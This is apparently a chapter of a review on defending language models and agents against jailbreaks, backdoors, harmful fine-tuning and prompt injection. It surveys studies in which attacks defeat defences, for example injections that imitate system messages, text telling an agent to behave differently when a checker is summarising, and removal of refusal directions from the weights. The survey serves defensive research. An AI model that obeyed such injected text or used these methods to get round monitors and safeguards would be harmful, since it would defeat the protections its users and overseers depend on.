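In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to withstand safety retraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, retraining cut a conventional backdoor's success rate from 95.2% to zero, but cut theirs only from 98.6% to 98.1%. When the trigger is present, their model's answers begin like a refusal and turn harmful later, much as in Kazdan and colleagues' attack. Retraining on refusals therefore mostly reinforces an opening that the model already produces.

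A defender who knows the exact wording of that opening can train the model to keep refusing after it. The table shows how well this worked and how much it harmed the model's other abilities. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction exactly.

| Defender's knowledge | ASR with the trigger | MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed |
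|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.6% | 47.5 | 74.9% |
| Opening known | 4.3% | 42.9 | 60.6% |
| Opening and trigger known | 0.0% | 42.2 | 53.2% |

The model's loss of ability may not come from the defender's knowledge of the opening. In another test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ordinary retraining lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 42.3 and barely weakened the backdoor. Retraining for more than twice as long brought the success rate down to the same 4.3%, but the score fell to 38.1. Knowing the opening thus gave the defender the same protection with a smaller drop in the MMLU-Pro score. They don't report how well the model followed instructions after ordinary retraining.

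Few defenders would know the opening word for word, and knowing only its general form helps less. The detector BEAT looks for inputs that change how a model responds to a harmful question. With its false-alarm rate set at 5%, it caught none of the triggered inputs when it examined the first 20 tokens of each answer, and 98% when it examined the first 30. But a version of the backdoor with a longer opening evaded it even when it examined 50 tokens.

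### Safeguards that the provider adds back

A provider that still runs the model can keep part of the safeguard outside the weights that the customer trains. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with their red flag token. They stored the training that produces the flag as a LoRA module, a compact set of weight changes that can be kept apart from the model. If *W* stands for the original weights, *A* for the changes made by the customer's training and *F* for the module, the provider serves a model with weights

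*W* + *A* + *F*

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 100 harmful examples and then added the module, which restored much of the model's ability to flag harmful answers, though catching more of them still meant more false alarms. A module for a flag that can only appear at the start of the answer did much worse, even when they added it several times. Combining the red flag module with one from adversarial training also gave good robustness. When they added the module after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model lost little of what it had learned.

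The fine-tuning attack was not adapted to the module. An informed customer could look for changes *A* that cancel the effect of *F*. The customer would not have *F*, but could train a similar module on a public model and practise on that, as one of Carlini and Wagner's attackers practised on a copy of an image detector.

Any-Depth Alignment keeps its probe outside the model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the probe once and then fine-tuned the model. They compared it with Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training, which exists only in the weights. After 50 steps of tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of Gemma-2-9B with the deeper training fell from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled. The probe still stopped more than 99% of such answers after 1,000 steps. After tuning on harmful examples, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

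Fine-tuning had evidently changed the model's writing much more than the activations that the probe reads. But the tuning was fairly gentle and wasn't designed to evade the probe. Evading the probe is harder through a fine-tuning service, because customers supply only text and can't train directly on the probe's score. They could still try many datasets and keep the one that lets the most answers through.

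Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, trained models to classify a request or a partial answer as harmful or harmless. The provider's software prompts the model for this classification before the answer begins and at intervals during it, and stops the answer if the model rates "harmful" as more likely than "harmless". To test the defence, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Attacks then succeeded 1% to 7% of the time, depending on how the harmful requests were disguised, compared with 39% to 78% when the model had only ordinary safety training.

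Checking only the request worked better than checking only the answer, with attack success rates of 1% to 8% compared with 10% to 33%. This seems to contradict the argument behind the reset token, that harm is easier to recognise in a half-written answer. But the answer check lets up to 32 tokens through before it first runs and doesn't withdraw them, so some attacks may have counted as successes because of those tokens.

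The main tests of *MetaDefense* did not target the verdict. The verdict is more exposed to attack than a separate probe because it comes from the same weights that the customer is training. A customer who knew how the software prompts the model for a verdict could try to train the model to give the wrong one.

### Models that lose their abilities under attack

No module or probe helps once the attacker runs the model, so some developers try to make the weights themselves resist harmful training. Wang, Zhu and Wang's method, SEAM, tries to make such training ruin the model. If *g<sub>h</sub>* is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g<sub>b</sub>* the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones, SEAM minimises

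*L* = *L*<sub>unlearn</sub> + *α* · *L*<sub>refuse</sub> + *β* · cos(*g<sub>h</sub>*, *g<sub>b</sub>*)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more training steps to recover them. The second keeps the model refusing harmful requests. The cosine term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker's training step of size *η* along −*g<sub>h</sub>* changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −*η*(*g<sub>h</sub>* · *g<sub>b</sub>*). With *g<sub>h</sub>* = (1, 0), *g<sub>b</sub>* = (−0.8, 0.6) and *η* = 0.1, that loss rises by about 0.08, so the model gets worse at ordinary answers as it gets better at harmful ones.

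On Llama-2-7B, SEAM barely affected ordinary performance. Mild fine-tuning on harmful examples left the model safe, while the strongest cut its average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the harmfulness score ended above 10% and the general score above 30%. No attack in their main comparison succeeded. In a separate test, they trained SEAM on half of the categories of harm in their dataset and attacked with examples from the other half. The mildest attack succeeded, raising the harmfulness score to 11.7% and leaving the general score at 49.7%, while stronger ones ruined the model as intended.

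In another attack, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary. The model resisted well, with a harmfulness score of 9.5% compared with 76.6% for an undefended model, but it did not self-destruct, and its general score stayed at 50.8%. The researchers also tried attacks that added a term for ordinary tasks or random noise, but left for future work attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities.

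SEAM's trap depends on the attacker training the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B without any training. They had protected the model with either SEAM or TAR, which trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Requests | SEAM, before | SEAM, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
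|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. This exaggerates SEAM's weakness only slightly, because ten versions chosen in advance on other requests still gave 70%, 96% and 93%. The figures for TAR are less certain, since another table in the same paper gives 77% for HarmBench. They also trained SEAM on different data from its developers, which may have weakened it. Still, SEAM had left the harmful knowledge in the model, and an attacker could reach it without triggering the collapse.

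Training for longer is another simple attack. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open models and continued the same harmful tuning for three passes through the data. The six included two self-destructive designs, CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B under the most intense tuning, the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B.

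A self-destructive defence allows harmfulness to rise as long as the model becomes useless, so a rise alone doesn't show that the defence failed. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. But Zloczower and colleagues used a fixed attack that took no account of the defence, and a real attacker could also change the data or the training method. *Token Buncher* (2025) found that harmful reinforcement learning made models more harmful than supervised tuning did and preserved more of their abilities, which a self-destructive defence tries to remove.

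*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tested an attacker who optimises the training data against the model. On three language models, the attack largely erased the advantage of CLAMP, a defence meant to make harmful training ineffective. The optimised data raised the rate of harmful answers by 45 to 67 percentage points more than the best of many random alterations did, so the gain came from knowledge of the model rather than from unusual-looking text.

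A developer could instead try to delete the weights involved in producing harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary models with models pruned in this way. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness and the pruned version scored 0.036. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen2.5-32B, where the scores were 0.224 and 0.153. Fine-tuning on harmless data is also a mild test, since an attacker with access to the weights could train the pruned model directly on harmful answers.

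## Tests of many safeguards by independent attackers

Most of the results so far come from a defence's own developers or from a team that re-examined a single defence. Developers may stop attacking too early, and a team that re-examines one defence may have picked an unusually weak one. Outsiders who attack many defences reduce both problems. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published attacks on 12 defences. They attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to work, choosing among gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers.

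### Defences trained into the model

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, which are meant to make harmful answers incoherent. Schwinn and Geisler had also reached 100%, but they used embeddings that no text can produce, while this attack used ordinary prompts. Its score combined the probability of a harmful target text with the output of HarmBench's own classifier, so the attacking model could have learned to exploit the classifier's errors. The researchers therefore checked the successes by hand.

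StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection by training a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the data it reads. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the planted text had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attack succeeded in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system message. This fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that models rely partly on style to tell who is speaking.

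They tested MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, travel bookings and chat messages, and software checks whether it carried out a planted instruction. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, but the automated search succeeded in 96% of 80 scenarios. MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, and the same search succeeded 100% of the time on the ordinary Llama. The fine-tuning therefore stopped very few attacks, though it did slow the attacker down. Successful searches needed a median of 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against the ordinary Llama.

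Other researchers have since broken MetaSecAlign, though their success depended on the method. *PISmith* (2026) tested a version with 8 billion weights on 13 benchmarks. Three search methods succeeded only 11% to 21% of the time on average. RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten, and *PISmith*'s own trained attacker did better still. The model would have seemed fairly robust to an evaluator who ran only the searches. On the 70-billion-weight version, the optimised attacks in *FlashRT* (2026) improved on a handwritten attack's success rate by at least 70%.

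### Prompts, detectors and secret checks

The other nine defences don't change the model's weights. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a string optimised to prevent harmful answers, but it failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks on HarmBench.

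Four of the safeguards are detectors that screen text for attacks: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search used each detector's confidence score as feedback. The table gives the AgentDojo results for two commercial models from 2025. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished, and the fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

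| Added defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR of fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR of search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR of search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
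| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Some of these defences hardly worked even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini only from 30% to 28%. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would stay even modestly robust if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

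Many successful injections presented the planted task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could answer the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary office email.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence did nearly as well against the search as Gemini with PIGuard, and still completed 72% of its tasks. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, so a static test would have given it a perfect score. The differences between the GPT-5 Mini rows are partly noise, because the search's results varied from run to run.

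The last two defences rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have. In Data Sentinel, a separate model is prompted to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If it fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains instructions. The attack had to pass this check and switch the main model to a different task, such as from judging a message's sentiment to deciding whether it is spam. The attack passed the check every time, and the main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. The successful text redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

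The 12 success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could and chose a different attack for each one. The goals therefore range from printing a phrase to obtaining instructions for a weapon. The researchers also allowed many queries, up to 800 per scenario in the search, which would be difficult to make on a service that suspends accounts after repeated alarms.

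None of the 12 defences uses a reset token, a red flag or a refusal token, so the results are only indirect evidence about those designs. An attacker could easily aim the reinforcement-learning attack at one of them by adding the token's probability to the score.

### What knowledge of the defence is worth

MELON, the other defence that relies on a secret, allows a direct measurement. It runs the agent a second time with a hidden task, which is to summarise the material. Suppose a publisher's AI assistant looks up the date of a book signing in an email that also contains a planted instruction to forward a manuscript. If the assistant tries to forward the manuscript in both runs, MELON stops it.

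Without details of the defence's design, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Given the full design, the search soon produced injections that told the agent to behave differently if it was summarising. The success rate rose to 95%, which cut the share of failed attacks by about four fifths.

The uninformed search could still test its injections on the defended system and use the results to improve them, so those 19 percentage points measure only the value of knowing the design. An attacker who can't practise on the defence at all does much worse. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured this for two of the eight defences they attacked in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. One is a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language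 model assigns low probability, such as a gibberish suffix. The other paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it.

| Defence and agent | ASR of strings made for the undefended agent | ASR of strings made for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

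To get past the filter, they used a method that generates readable strings. Against paraphrasing, they first found a string that controlled the agent, then a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one intact.

The other six defences were two detectors, three changes to the prompt, and fine-tuning on attacks that had failed. Fine-tuning, the only one trained into the model, cut the success rate of plain injections on Vicuna from 56% to 12%. Against detectors, the attack minimised a weighted sum of the agent's loss and the detector's loss if both models used the same tokenizer. Otherwise, it alternated between the two losses at each step. One detector had caught 61% of plain injections, but it caught only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case, although plain injections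 had succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had white-box access to both the agents and the defences, and they never combined two defences. Their attack optimised only the agent's next action. Stealing data takes two actions, reading it and sending it, and the attack helped little with the second. On 16 AgentDojo cases, where the agent reads about four times as much text, the attack succeeded 31% and 44% of the time against the two defences they tried there.

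White-box attacks sometimes do worse than black-box ones. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG, a white-box attack, with a black-box search on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. They attribute the gap to GCG's optimisation being unstable within a reasonable budget. Injections made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, unlike the jailbreak suffixes that Huang and colleagues transferred to GPT-4o.

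The gap between static and adaptive attacks is often smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. Its size appears to depend on the defences chosen and on how hard the attackers try.

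### Pop-ups aimed at web agents

A web agent clicks and types on websites for its user. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for two kinds of web agent. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both kinds ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

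The benchmark has 360 pages, half for each kind of agent. They combine ten websites, six pop-ups and three traps. A typical pop-up shows a message that the session has expired and the agent should sign in again. Nothing visible is harmful, but its button downloads a file or leads to a fake sign-in or permission page. The attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission before the defence intervenes.

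In the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defence but not its weights, and rewrote the pop-up's wording and background using feedback from up to ten attempts. The attack's success rate averaged 91.99% over 11 defences of the browser-use agent and 91.87% over 10 defences of the computer-use agent.

Adaptation explains only part of those averages. The original pop-ups succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time with no defence, and about 81% and 78% of the time on average with defences, because most defences barely reduced their success. Only three defences reduced it much, and adaptation removed a good part of that benefit in most cases.

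| Defence and type of agent | ASR of original pop-ups | ASR of adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction, computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context examples, computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard's good early result was largely accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which was triggered by the plain borders on the original pages. DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task. On the browser-use agent, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

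The performance of WARD, a trained detector, depends heavily on the attack's wording. Both versions of WARD reduced the success rate of an older benchmark's pop-ups, which state their harmful aim openly, to zero, but 87% to 92% of attacks with the new pop-ups still succeeded. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained one version on their own pages. None of the original pop-ups succeeded after that, but false alarms on similar harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. This test was static and used the kind of page the detector had trained on, much like the test that the retrained digit classifier passed before Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

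### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants together beat every challenge. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The organisers did not tell participants which defences, if any, they faced, so participants worked by trial and error. They beat MELON 69 times and Spotlighting 265 times. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of attempts succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much they had practised.

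Automated attackers have improved since then. In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described an attacking model of the same name, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing as its largest reinforcement-learning runs. They tested it on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack, roughly matched the human contestants, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either.

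By autumn 2026, attacks written by people in such contests succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* why these low rates are weak evidence of safety. They had 16 AI agents work in teams of two on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 queries. Each attack tried to make the model perform a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging a blood-pressure reading. Because the call is harmless, a model can resist the attack only by detecting that the instruction came from the wrong source.

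With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in 90 to 99 of 100 scenarios against six models, including Kimi K3 and three versions of Gemini Flash. It succeeded in 34 against Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google had turned off its safeguards outside the model, so the result reflects the model's own training. However, Google was testing its own product here.

The success rate depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, the swarm did not succeed against Argon within 150 queries in any of 100 scenarios. That result would normally rule out a success rate above 3%, but only for that attacker. With Argon as the attacker, the rate was 13% after 150 queries and 34% after 320. An evaluation can therefore go out of date when better attackers become available, even if the defended model has not changed.

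### Defences that held

Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-then-execute defences such as CaMeL because their attack had little chance of succeeding against them. In these designs, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction planted in the text can't add an action. But the agent also can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the text contains, such as carrying out the requests in an email.

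Progent is less restrictive. Software checks every tool call against a set of rules, and a language model updates the rules as the task proceeds. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that tried to persuade the model to update the rules in its favour by presenting the harmful action as already authorised, but it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

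The tailored attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that the tailored attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, and in one of the three simulated workplaces attacks never succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds its security tools on the same principle. Still, the rules were harder to get around than a detector would be, because the attacker had to achieve the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

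*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets that a model had been given. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

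Such a check can work because the developer knows the secrets in advance and can specify what the software should look for. The publisher of the detective novels could block every answer that contains the murderer's name. But a reader could still ask whether the murderer is the butler, and the chatbot could give away the ending by answering "yes".

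## Training safeguards against adaptive attackers

A developer who expects adaptive attacks can include attacks in training. The easiest way is to collect attacks that worked and train the model once to resist them. Suppose the publisher of the detective novels gathers 100 questions that got the murderer's name out of its chatbot, and trains the chatbot to answer each with SPOILER. Readers wrote those questions for the old chatbot, and they can now look for others that get the name out of the retrained one. The retrained digit classifier failed this way when Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

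The publisher could instead pay a tester to attack the chatbot again after each round of training, and add the attacks that succeed to the next round's training data. Researchers call this adversarial training. It costs more, and the result depends on which attacks the tester tries. If the tester only tries role-play, the chatbot may not learn to resist anything else.

### The min-max objective

Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the idea as a single objective for image classifiers:

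min<sub>*θ*</sub> *E* [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ Δ</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, and Δ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. *L* is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change *δ* that raises the loss most for the current weights. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those worst cases. With a fixed stock of attacks, the developer works out *δ* only once, for the starting weights, and keeps using it while *θ* changes.

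Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps. Searches from different starting points ended with different images but similar losses, which suggests that each came close to the worst case. Training on these attacks made the network resistant to attacks of the same kind. Madry and colleagues point out that a gradient attack still reliably succeeds against a network trained only on attacks borrowed from similar networks. They therefore claim robustness only against attackers who use gradients and stay within Δ.

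Both parts of the objective are harder to apply to language models. An attacker can write almost any text, so Δ has no natural limit. The inner search is also slow because GCG needs many queries for each suffix. Different searches on the same model also give very different results. For example, training against only the attack tailored to the reset token would have missed AutoDAN, which did far better on Gemma.

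Developers therefore take shortcuts. STShield's training uses eight gradient steps on the embeddings. Other developers train a second model to write the attacks, or use a fixed set of attacks and hope that the resistance will generalise to others. No outside team appears to have published an attack on any of the four 2026 defences described below, so all the figures for these defences come from their developers.

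### Treating a disguised request like a plain one

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a harmless-looking story. Activation consistency training teaches a model to process the wrapped request as if the wrapping were not there. Irpan and colleagues tried it on ordinary chat models in 2025, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell applied it to five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026).

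Each training example pairs a plain prompt with a wrapped version. If *a* is the original model's activation on the plain prompt and *a*′ is the activation of the model in training on the wrapped one, the training minimises

*L* = Σ ‖*a*′<sub>wrapped</sub> − *a*<sub>plain</sub>‖²

The sum runs over every layer and over the tokens shared at the end of both prompts, usually about six. Most of these are the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. A second term of the same form keeps the activations on harmless prompts unchanged.

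Suppose an activation had only two numbers. It is (1, 0) when a reader asks the detective chatbot who the murderer is, and (0.4, 0.6) when the reader claims to be a proofreader who needs the name. The squared distance between them is 0.72, and training reduces it by moving the second activation towards the first. Since the chatbot declines the plain question, it should then decline the proofreader's too. For prompt injection, the plain prompt is the same document without the planted instruction, so the model learns to respond as if the instruction were not there.

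Shah and colleagues compared this with output training, in which the model learns to answer the wrapped prompt exactly as the original model answered the plain one. For a reasoning model, each answer can include thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Both methods used a fixed set of attacks, about 100 rewritten requests per model for jailbreaks and 500 documents with planted instructions for injections. But like the developers of the rebuilt JBShield, Shah and colleagues tested the finished models against adaptive attacks. For each defended model, Shah's team trained a new attacking model by reinforcement learning. A jailbreak counted as successful if any of 40 attempts at a request worked, and an injection if any of eight suffixes made the answer begin with a specified word.

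| Model | Jailbreak ASR, no defence | Jailbreak ASR, output training | Jailbreak ASR, activation training | Injection ASR, no defence | Injection ASR, output training | Injection ASR, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
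| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |

A static test would have missed most of this weakness. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections from the same benchmark succeeded 2.5% of the time after output training and 0.7% after activation training, while the new attackers succeeded 94.4% and 59.3% of the time, respectively. Some of the difference comes from counting the best of eight attempts, but that can't explain all of it.

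The jailbreak results are much better than the injection results, and one reason may be that the jailbreaks used in training resembled those in the test. The rewritten requests in the training came from PAIR, and the attacking model started from examples of PAIR prompts. Training used two kinds of injection, while the injection attacker started from a wider range of patterns, such as forged system messages. The injection attacker also had an easier goal, since it only had to make the model produce one word rather than detailed harmful instructions.

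Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks that use gradients. IRIS, which suppresses a refusal direction, is an obvious one to test because a single direction controls the refusals that this training added to Qwen3-8B.

Activation training did hold up when Shah and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. All five activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models followed the supplied reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could continue the supplied reasoning, it wrote another 342 tokens on average before changing course, and then refused 95% of the time. However, nobody optimised the supplied reasoning against the defended models.

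The jailbreak version of activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop, from 83.1% to 75.2%. MMLU does not measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a likely side effect of treating disguised requests like plain ones.

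### Training an attacker and a defender together

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, put a learning attacker inside the loop. One model writes jailbreaks and another answers them, and the training updates them in turn, ten steps at a time. A third model, GPT-4.1, gives each answer a score *A* between 0 and 1 for how fully it meets the harmful goal. The attacker tries to raise *A*, and the defender tries to maximise

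*E*<sub>harmful</sub>[1 − *A*] + *E*<sub>harmless</sub>[*H*]

where *H* scores how helpful the defender is on harmless requests. Without the second term, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The learning method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same request. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attacks succeeds fully and the others fail, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attack gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so the attacker learns to write attacks more like the successful one. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and neither model learns anything from that request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender paired with an untrained attacker soon dominates, so they trained the attacker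 alone first.

The defender was Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, the table includes published results for two earlier joint-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates on standard sets of harmful prompts. The last two show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model did not refuse.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
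|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| New method, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| New method, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker seems to have produced a safer defender, which fits the idea that the training loop is limited by how well its inner search finds attacks. But repeated runs of the full method varied by about 5 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 6 on DAN, so the small difference on DAN is weak evidence. The safer defender also refused 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.8%. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%.

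Every figure in the table comes from a static test. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the defender against an adaptive attacker, but they did not then freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, which Shah and colleagues did. The attacker's reward fell and levelled off during training, but this could mean either that the defender had become robust or that the attacker had stopped generating new kinds of attack.

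Some evidence supports the second explanation. The attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, and two methods for keeping its output varied did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may be why the defender did poorly on DAN, a collection of handwritten prompts that tell the model it can "do anything now". Such prompts were probably unlike anything the attacker wrote.

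The reported defenders also trained only against single messages, although an attacker who spreads a request over a conversation is stronger. Against GPT-4.1, the same team's attacker succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with one message and 91.0% when it could send up to five and read the replies.

### Rescaling attention heads

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's weights alone and turn some of its attention heads up or down. At each token of the prompt, a selected head's output is multiplied by

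*α* = exp(log 5 · tanh(*q* · *w* / √*d* + *b*))

where *q* is the list of *d* numbers that determines what the head looks for at that token, and *w* and *b* are learned. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. The training chooses which 20% of heads to rescale at the same time as it learns the factors. It teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts in its usual words and to answer harmless ones as before.

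This takes about a minute and needs no attacker, only 30 examples, half of them harmful. Obidov and colleagues then ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, with 235 prompts for each attack. The models rejected 85.23% of the attacks on average, up from about 59% without the defence.

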